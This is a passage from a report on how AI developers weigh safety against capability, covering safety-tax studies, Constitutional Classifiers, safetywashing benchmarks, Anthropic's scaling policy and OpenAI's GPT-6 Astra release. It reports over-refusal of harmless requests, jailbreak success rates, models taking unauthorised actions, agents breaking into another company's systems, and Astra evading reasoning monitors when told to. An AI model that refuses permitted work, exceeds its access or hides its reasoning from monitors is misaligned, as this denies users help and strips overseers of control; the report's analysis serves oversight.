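| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Accuracy fell by about 0.5 points for each percentage-point drop in harmful answers. With SafeChain, accuracy fell about half as much per point, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions.

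Safety training sometimes reduced reasoning accuracy without making the model safer. Training another reasoning model, LIMO32B, with SafeChain lowered its accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while the share of its answers that were harmful went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A developer with those results would have no trade-off to make, because the original model was better at reasoning and about as safe.

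*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) suggests that much of the tax comes from changing more of the model than safety requires. Ordinary retraining can alter every number in a model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original numbers and trains a small correction to add to them. In its smallest form, the correction to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers has 8,192 adjustable values instead of nearly 17 million.

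Researchers trained three reasoning models on the DirectRefusal data, once with ordinary retraining and once with LoRA. The two methods made the models about equally safe, but LoRA kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses on some tests and an improvement in one model. LoRA did not prevent the loss of capability in a model trained to follow ordinary instructions instead of to reason. The researchers did not test whether the models could be tricked into giving harmful answers.

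*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes another attempt to protect reasoning during safety training, which freezes the parts of the model most important for reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the remedies in earlier studies still left a slight loss, and it defines the tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause. The LoRA results are a good reason to prefer the definition in *SAVeR²*, which leaves open whether a tax exists.

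### Refusals and computing costs

Safety measures can also make a model turn away legitimate users. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of Anthropic's Claude models screen genetic sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless sequences and 82.8% of the toxin sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. The difference between Sonnet and Opus on toxins is small enough to be chance, so Sonnet's extra refusals of harmless sequences may have had no safety benefit. Refusing isn't necessarily safe in this task either, because a model that refuses to look at a sequence hasn't checked it.

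Developers can also add separate filters without changing the main model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's safeguards. The company wrote rules about permitted and forbidden content, used language models to generate examples, and trained classifiers on those examples to screen both questions and answers.

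With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports how Anthropic reduced these costs. An "exchange classifier" judges each answer together with the question. A two-stage system runs a lightweight classifier on everything and sends suspicious cases to one that uses more compute. The final version replaces the lightweight classifier with a "linear probe", which needs almost no extra compute because it uses signals the main model has already computed.

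| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Refusals per 100,000 user requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Two-stage | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
| Final version | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

Anthropic's engineers eased much of the conflict by redesigning the system. Their final version beats the older one on all three measures, though refusals fell less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the earlier paper, but in their own table the older system's rate is only 0.073%.

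Cunningham and colleagues call the final version the best trade-off, but it refuses 14 more requests per 100,000 than the two-stage system before it. They evidently accepted the extra refusals for an eightfold cut in computing. The evidence that the final version is more secure is weak, because testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on it and five in 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system. If both systems were equally secure, testers would still have found at most one in the final version nearly half the time.

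For most of their comparisons, the researchers set the classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection and then measured how many attacks got through. *Safe RLHF* sets a limit on harm, whereas this approach limits refusals and seeks as much safety as possible within that limit. Both approaches are reasonable, but if the technology falls short, users would face more refusals under a limit on harm, and more attacks would succeed under a limit on refusals.

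### When a safety score measures capability

Such comparisons are useful only if the safety score measures something other than capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on dozens of models in *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are reversed.

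| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

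About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues examined closely tracked capability. They warn that a company could train a larger model, watch these scores rise, and present the result as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing". The same correlation can also distort a weighted comparison. A company that gives safety a weight of 0.6 but measures it with TruthfulQA is largely counting capability twice. The conflict between safety and capability would then seem to disappear, regardless of how the models responded to requests for help with a crime.

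Some negative correlations come from what a benchmark counts as safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* points out that GPT-5 could rate as less safe than the much older GPT-2 because GPT-2 isn't capable enough to help design a weapon. The correlation can also depend on the formula used. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two common ways. For language models, one measure correlated with accuracy at 0.96 and the other at only 0.20.

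Later work supports the warning but makes the overall pattern less clear. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe. Models' scores on safe and unsafe records together had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, but this fell to 0.16 when the researchers counted only how often a model correctly recognised safe records. On R-Judge's official measure, a program that called every record unsafe would have beaten five of the 21 models with usable results.

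Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off that disappeared when they included more models. Among seven models, those better at recognising safe records on R-Judge tended to do worse on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. The correlation was −0.64, but it was 0.02 among 18 models. A quarter of randomly chosen groups of seven models showed a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction, so a company that compares only a few models could easily find a conflict that isn't there.

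AgentHarm scores can also make an incompetent agent look safe, because they depend on how much of a harmful task the agent completes. An agent that tries to commit fraud and fails can score as well as one that refuses. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that gains in capability and safety are only partly correlated. It adds that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than general improvements in capability would predict.

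### What an outsider can reconstruct

*Safe RLHF* is unusually well documented. Dai and colleagues published their data and code, the limits for the three rounds (0, −3 and −3), the starting values of λ, and the seven fixed weights they had tried, so other researchers can vary these choices. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the published reward model, cost model and data to test a new method, and ran all its experiments on a single graphics card.

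Some of the most important judgments are made in labeling the data rather than in choosing the settings. Annotators could label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, including terrorism and child abuse as well as adult content and controversial political topics. Someone who thinks a chatbot should discuss politics freely would need to change the labels and retrain the cost model, because relaxing the limit would also relax the restrictions on terrorism.

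OpenAI's account of safe-completion training explains the general choice well, giving the formula, the grading instructions and results for a version trained to refuse. But the full content policy is internal and the test prompts come from users' conversations, so outsiders can't recalculate the safety scores or see the size of the penalty for a borderline violation.

Anthropic published its classifiers' rules, the results for three systems it improved on, and the weights that combine the two classifiers in the final version (0.55 and 0.45). Sharma and colleagues say they left out some details to keep the system secure. That is a fair reason for withholding details that would help an attacker, but not for withholding why they chose a refusal rate of 0.1% instead of 0.05% or 0.2%.

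A company that trains with a limit could publish more without giving away the model. It could report the limit, the final value of λ, and test results from versions trained with a tighter and a looser limit. Outsiders could not repeat the training, but they could see how much helpfulness the company gave up for safety and how much safer the model could have been.

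## How AI companies weigh risk against benefit when they release models

The largest AI developers have written policies for deciding whether to release a trained model that might help cause a catastrophe. These policies are trade-off methods because they are meant to settle conflicts between the safety reasons for holding a model back and the performance reasons for releasing it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted its policy in September 2023. The policy relied on limits at first, but since February 2026 it has called for the company to argue that a model's benefits justify its risks.

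### A promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) described levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched each level to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the company committed to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level before adequate safeguards were ready.

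This limit on risk applied regardless of how useful a model was. To hold Anthropic to its promise, an outsider needed to know whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the safeguards were in place.

Precise rules also made small failures visible. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Nobody could have noticed the delay if the policy had required only "regular" tests. To avoid rushed testing, Anthropic then extended the deadline to six months, which may have been sensible.

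Anthropic also loosened some limits as it approached them. Under the October 2024 version of its policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without help no longer triggered stricter safeguards automatically, only more testing. On 14 May 2025 the company decided that its ASL-3 security measures did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards the same month. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and few employees would be able to steal a model. This reason is plausible, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a limit because it learned something or because it was about to fail to meet it.

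The early versions also contained an escape clause, so the promise to pause was never unconditional. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. By October 2024 a footnote covered the more ordinary case of a rival endangering the world by being about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because its models would add little to the risk, but it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

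### Deciding that a model has crossed the line

Under the early policy, the company itself decided whether a model had crossed the threshold. If a model had, the company would have to pay for new safeguards or stop work. This gave it a reason to keep testing when the evidence was unclear, as it often was.

When it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the policy's thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials finish.

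The threshold for automating AI research was just as hard to judge. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that such decisions were becoming more subjective than it would like. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the finding rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. The employees may well have been best placed to judge, but their employer would have faced new obligations if they had said the model crossed the threshold.

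Anthropic did not always act on this incentive. It says that it introduced the relevant safeguards in unclear cases as a precaution, and the ASL-3 safeguards of May 2025 proved manageable. It expected the higher levels to be much harder to meet, citing a RAND report in which protection against the most capable state hackers is described as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose.

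### The argument from other companies

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the promise is a collective action problem. The risk to the public depends on what every developer does. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. A lone pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

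Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose there are two companies, one careful and one careless.

| What the companies do | Chance of a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both continue | 2% |
| Only the careful one pauses | 3% |
| Both pause | 1% |

If the careless company would never pause, the careful one does harm by pausing alone. But its pause might persuade the rival to follow or prompt a government to act. If *p* is the probability that the rival follows, the risk after a pause is (3 − 2*p*)%, which is lower than the 2% risk without a pause when *p* is more than one half. If a lone pause would raise the risk only to 2.2%, the careful company should pause when *p* is more than one sixth.

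Nobody has measured these numbers. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company's argument leaves out many possible effects of a lone pause. This is a fair criticism of any version of the argument that treats *p* as zero, but it does not show that *p* is high.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company does better for itself by continuing, whatever its rivals do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down. A company that cares only about sales and one that cares about public safety may behave in the same way while their rivals continue, but if the rivals stop, the first can be expected to race ahead and the second to stop too. A company that says it continues for the sake of public safety can make that argument more credible by saying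 in advance what it will do if others slow down.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

Version 3.0 partly does this by separating what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security that could stop well-funded attackers. Readers can compare the two columns to see which protections Anthropic thinks are necessary but won't promise to provide alone.

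Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, still requires a delay in some circumstances. A "highly capable" model is one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
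| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments fit the collective action argument, since they apply when a delay would not let a careless rival take the lead. But the first two apply only if Anthropic has "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors, who keep much of that evidence secret. In a close race with one careless company, neither would require a delay. The policy also says that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so.

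### When every company's contribution looks small

Anthropic has replaced its general promise to pause with a requirement to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, the company must assess the risks that remain after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report and make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

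The procedure is stricter when a decision depends on marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies each offer a model, and an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards on any one of them. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tries all five succeeds about 97% of the time. Without one of the models, the figure falls only to 94%. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds just 3 percentage points, although together they have raised the risk from zero to 97%.

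The policy tries to prevent companies from using this calculation to avoid responsibility for the risks they pose. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves.

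This is a real check because it prevents the two executives who would otherwise decide from acting on the most convenient argument on their own. Its weak point is the word "major", because the executives could describe marginal risk as a supporting consideration and avoid the vote. A simpler test would be whether the company would still go ahead if it had no competitors. If it would not, the decision depended on marginal risk.

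### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. One long section deals with misalignment, which here means a model acting on dangerous goals that its developers did not intend. Anthropic bases its argument on eight main claims and states its conclusion in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

Verbal probabilities can be too vague to show whether a risk is acceptable. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, unknown misalignment that affects everything they do, and "somewhat likely" that it would prevent a catastrophe if they did. If "very unlikely" means 2% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the problem exists and nobody prevents the harm is 0.8%. With the equally natural readings of 5% and 55%, it is 2.25%, almost three times as high. Someone who thinks the benefits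 justify a risk of up to 1% would accept the models on the first reading and reject them on the second.

The policy does not require Anthropic to express benefits in numbers either. The company's February report described the benefits in one part and decided whether they justified the risks in another. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company judged that its models passed a societal cost-benefit test. But the policy does not assign numerical values to risks or weights to benefits, and it does not specify how bad a rating must be before the company has to stop. Outsiders can therefore disagree with Anthropic's reasons but can't test how different weights would change the decision.

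The policy also does not require Anthropic to distinguish between the people who benefit and the people who bear the risk. It aims for benefits to exceed costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Anthropic's customers and investors receive a large share of the benefits, while a catastrophe could kill people who never used its products. Even if total benefits exceeded total costs, that would not settle whether those people should have to accept the risk, as Kelman argued about cost-benefit analysis in general.

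The ratings had little visible effect on what Anthropic released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. When Anthropic later released Claude Fable 5.1, it again rated the risk "low". A company can reasonably release a model with that rating, but readers don't know what rating would have stopped the release.

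The biggest decision in the report concerned Model 2, an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Anthropic's best public model and that the company did not plan to release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz suggests several good reasons: the model might have been specialised for internal work, too dangerous to release, or likely to speed up other companies. The decision shows that Anthropic gave up revenue for safety if danger was the reason, but not if the model was simply an internal tool.

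The report was more explicit about past failures. Anthropic must disclose noteworthy cases in which it departed from its stated safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on one such disclosure, which covered eleven months. A company that only wanted to look safe would have preferred to omit this disclosure.

The record therefore meets part of the test for an explicit trade-off. The policy specifies who decides and requires reasons, but the reasons do not always show what the company gave up. Outsiders cannot audit the decision because they cannot vary the inputs and see when the answer changes. The company is not laundering the decision as long as it presents the result as its executives' judgment, but it would come close if it said only that "the model passed the cost-benefit test".

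### A threshold crossed on a forecast

The new policy gave Anthropic less reason to avoid declaring that it had crossed a threshold, because a declaration no longer led to a general pause. The case of the threshold for automating AI research gives some idea of whether this made the company more open.

One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the speed of progress. By "double", Anthropic means that capabilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined gain is ninefold, so a year at double speed would need an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily be enough to double the speed of progress.

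On 8 July 2026 Anthropic changed the definition to make clear that AI tools do not meet it by merely offsetting a slowdown. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual speed without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to normal, they have doubled the speed compared with what would have happened without them. This does not count under the revised policy because overall progress has not accelerated. Anthropic reasons that the threshold is meant to detect AI that improves itself faster and faster, and steady progress gives less reason to expect that.

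The change took effect a week before the date that the August report covers. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in that report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A critic could suspect that Anthropic had adjusted the definition to avoid crossing the threshold.

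Later events make that less likely. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. A company trying to avoid the threshold could have waited for firmer evidence. But the statement appeared in a prospectus, and companies that hide known risks from investors can face lawsuits, so the law may have encouraged Anthropic's candour at least as much as its own policy did.

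The declaration also exposed a gap in the policy. The policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one, or if a Risk Report both has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. Anthropic said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Anthropic could thus have met the threshold without having a model that automatically triggers a review. The gap may matter little in practice, because Anthropic had already invited outside evaluators.

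### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic paused some of its work after dropping the promise. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced another delay of at least six weeks.

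Accounts differ on what Anthropic delayed. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to a model's public release and limits on employees' use of it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, writes that the company pushed back the training of its next generation. A company that delays a release loses sales but can keep using the model to build the next one, whereas delaying training slows its progress.

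Amodei said that in one case Anthropic had paused the general release of new models because the classifiers that detect misuse were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This is an explicit trade-off, since he named both the safety problem and what the company gave up. Outsiders could audit it if Anthropic had also published the standard. The company has already published its classifiers' rates of weaknesses and refusals, so it could state a target in the same units without telling attackers how to get past them.

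The pause may also have hurt Anthropic less than the collective action argument suggests. The company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors don't always punish a pause, since it covers only one morning and rumours of an encryption breakthrough at the company had circulated that weekend.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the AI industry should slow down, though he still calls stopping development infeasible and undesirable. He proposes a legal waiting period before a company can use a much more powerful model to help build its successor. Nolan puts this period at perhaps 60 to 90 days and reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on its own. The difference is a rare public measure of how much more delay Anthropic will accept if its competitors must also wait.

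### A broken promise or an honest one

Critics think Anthropic promised to stop and then withdrew the promise when keeping it was about to become expensive. The timing gives this view some support, because Anthropic published version 3.0 two weeks after admitting that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that its models had reached the threshold for automating research. Distrust had grown by November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the company's risk-taking, published the day before its shares went on sale. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates and winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Hiscott and Hendrycks work for the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement, so their account is not neutral.

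Researchers at GovAI came to prefer that Anthropic be candid rather than make promises it would not keep. There is a good case for this, because a government that believes a company will stop at a certain point may put off preparing for what happens if it doesn't. A company that openly says it might continue gives the government a reason to act sooner. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish its reasons while a decision can still attract criticism, whereas under the old one it might have argued in private about whether a model had crossed the line.

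The candour of Anthropic's new policy does not make up for everything lost from the old one. Under the old policy, an employee or a journalist could say in advance what Anthropic was supposed to do, and could accuse it of breaking its word if it did something else. Under the new one, the company can defend almost any decision by explaining itself, except in the few situations that require a delay. Limits are most useful when people are tempted to make an exception, which is also when a case-by-case argument is easiest to bend.

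Anthropic had options between an open-ended promise and no promise. It could have promised, for example, to hold back any model for two months if its classifiers missed a published standard, whatever its competitors did. A pause that short is unlikely to lose the company its lead to a careless rival, which is the concern behind the collective action argument. Anthropic has now delayed its work for about two months without having promised to.

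### OpenAI and a "Critical" model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework still uses limits. If a model reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

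OpenAI's phrase "sufficiently minimize" is ambiguous. Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but a sufficient reduction can stop once the risk is small enough. The phrase does not specify how small that is, or how much cost is too much. "Gross disproportion" in British safety law is just as vague, but it at least requires the owner to justify leaving a safeguard out.

The company first applied the standard to a Critical model in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In expert tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. It also found and used two unknown flaws during a test meant to cover known ones.

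OpenAI delayed parts of the work while it strengthened its safeguards. It had already paused some training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI held back some larger training runs of future Astra versions for longer, and restarted a major one on 28 August, after new security requirements were in place. It released Astra on 3 September.

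These delays are better evidence that safety influenced decisions than a table of scores would be, because the company lost time. But an actual break-in led to the training pause, and it is hard to know whether a test result alone would have done the same.

OpenAI also said the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including that of people defending computer systems, and that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cybersecurity abilities at first. It accepted that monitoring Astra whenever the model uses software tools would take significant computing power. These trade-offs are documented more explicitly than most.

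OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were sufficient, but outsiders can't easily examine that judgment. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cybersecurity rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each of an attacker's attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Separate classifiers and account monitoring should stop many of the requests that the model fails to refuse. Whether the remaining risk is small enough depends on how these layers work together and how much harm one success could do. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would also have judged the safeguards sufficient if Astra had refused only 85% of requests.

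Some of the evidence was also mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra a Pareto improvement on two measures, because it handled unsafe requests more safely and refused fewer harmless ones. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. But Astra was worse on another measure of safety, because it was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When testers told it to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

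OpenAI therefore accepted a greater risk of missing Astra's misbehaviour in exchange for a model that was less likely to misbehave. The company pointed out that the evasion occurred mostly when testers asked for it, and that Astra was better behaved overall. This is a reasonable argument for release, but Astra's ability to hide its reasoning weakens it, because such a model may also be harder to test for good behaviour.

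OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, gave its reasons and disclosed a result that counted against the model, so its account isn't laundering. But it didn't name anyone who made the decision. It also announced the Critical rating just two days before the release, when it already planned to make Astra available soon, which left outsiders almost no time to object.

### What companies allow themselves when rivals are careless

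Google DeepMind also has a policy based on thresholds, the Frontier Safety Framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own early policy. Under the September 2025 version, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", Google DeepMind reviews a written argument that the risks have been reduced to a manageable level before releasing the model publicly. The company extended these reviews to large internal uses of models that are very good at AI research. The word "manageable", like "sufficiently", leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

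Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI based its case for Astra on its own safeguards, not on this clause.

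The conditions make the clause more explicit than a private decision to follow the competition. But standards could still fall a long way if several companies had similar clauses. Suppose three companies' safeguards would stop 95%, 90% and 60% of serious attacks. The second company sees what the third has released and weakens its safeguards so that they stop only 70%. The first can then weaken its own to 75%. Both still have stronger safeguards than the competitor they were responding to, and both can argue that attackers would have used the weakest model anyway.

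## Who can check a recorded trade-off

Anthropic and OpenAI publish reasons for their release decisions, but readers can't check those reasons because they lack much of the evidence the executives had. An outside auditor who saw that evidence could check them on the public's behalf.

### What an auditor needs

Suppose the company with three language models has released B, which broke a safety rule in 4% of tests and scored 80 on work tasks. An auditor would need six things to check that decision.

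| What the auditor needs | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The rejected options | See whether anyone considered A, C, a delay or a limited release |
| The raw scores | Recalculate the totals and see how close each result came to a limit |
| The weights or limits | Find out how far they would have to move before A won |
| Dissenting views | Learn what the totals left out, such as a tester's unease |
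| The date of each judgment | Tell whether the team set its weights before it saw the scores |
| Authority to publish | Inform the public if the company ignores the findings |

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report shows why the raw scores matter. The public version stated accurately that AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two, but readers could not tell how close to two the estimate was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two was plausible. The evaluator METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

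### Why the date matters

A record written after the decision proves little because its author can choose weights that favor the option already selected. Models A and B tie at a safety weight of 0.5, so a manager could justify either one with many different weights.

Such a table can even be a reason for suspicion. Suppose an auditor thinks the company is equally likely to have weighed the models honestly or to have fitted the weights to a decision it had already made for B. Honest weighing would favour B half the time, while fitted weights would always favour it. If the table favours B, the probability that the company fitted the weights rises from one half to two-thirds.

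Fixing the trade-off weights before testing prevents the company from choosing them to suit the results, but file dates are easy to change. The company could therefore give an outsider a copy of the weights before testing starts. If the weights are confidential, it could instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. When the company reveals the file, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that nobody has edited it. The auditor would also have to check that the company had not published hashes of several sets of weights, planning to reveal only the convenient one.

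Companies already record when they made some of their judgments. Anthropic keeps past versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy online, some with the edits marked, so anyone can check when it changed a limit. It does not publish drafts of its Risk Reports, though the drafts would show whether its view of the risks changed after it decided to release a model.

Records written later still have some use. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic update, published after the launch, disclosed that expert testers had been uneasy. That admission is credible because it made the company look worse.

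### What the law requires

Some laws and official guidance require companies to record the conflict between two goals, while others require only the resulting judgment about risk.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to document trade-offs. Under Annex IV, providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must document decisions about any trade-off in the technical solutions they adopted to comply with the Act's requirements. A provider that made a hiring system more accurate but less robust would have to record that choice. But it might not have to record a decision to skip a safeguard that was too expensive, if the system met the requirements without it.

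The provider must prepare the documentation before putting the system on the market, but could still write it after making the choice. Regulators can demand to see it, but the public cannot. The duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under a different annex, which covers key design choices and the reasons for them but does not mention trade-offs.

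The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign its safety chapter must set and justify criteria for deciding whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable. They must also tell the EU's AI Office how and why they decided to go ahead with a model. A developer could meet these terms by explaining why the risk was below its limit, without describing what it would have given up by setting a lower limit.

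California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments. They may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law does not require them to record trade-offs between safety and other goals.

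The UK Information Commissioner's guidance on AI and data protection gives the most detail on trade-offs, such as that between privacy and accuracy. It advises organisations to document how they identified and assessed each trade-off, why they adopted or rejected technical approaches, how they set priorities, and why they made the final decision. It explains how to meet a legal duty to show compliance but is not itself law, and it covers only personal data.

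| Rule | Does it cover the conflict itself? | Who can read the record |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex IV | Yes, for technical choices made to comply with the Act | Regulators |
| EU Code of Practice | Only indirectly, through the reasons for going ahead | The AI Office, with some summaries for the public |
| California's SB 53 | No, only the framework and the assessed risks | The public, apart from redactions |
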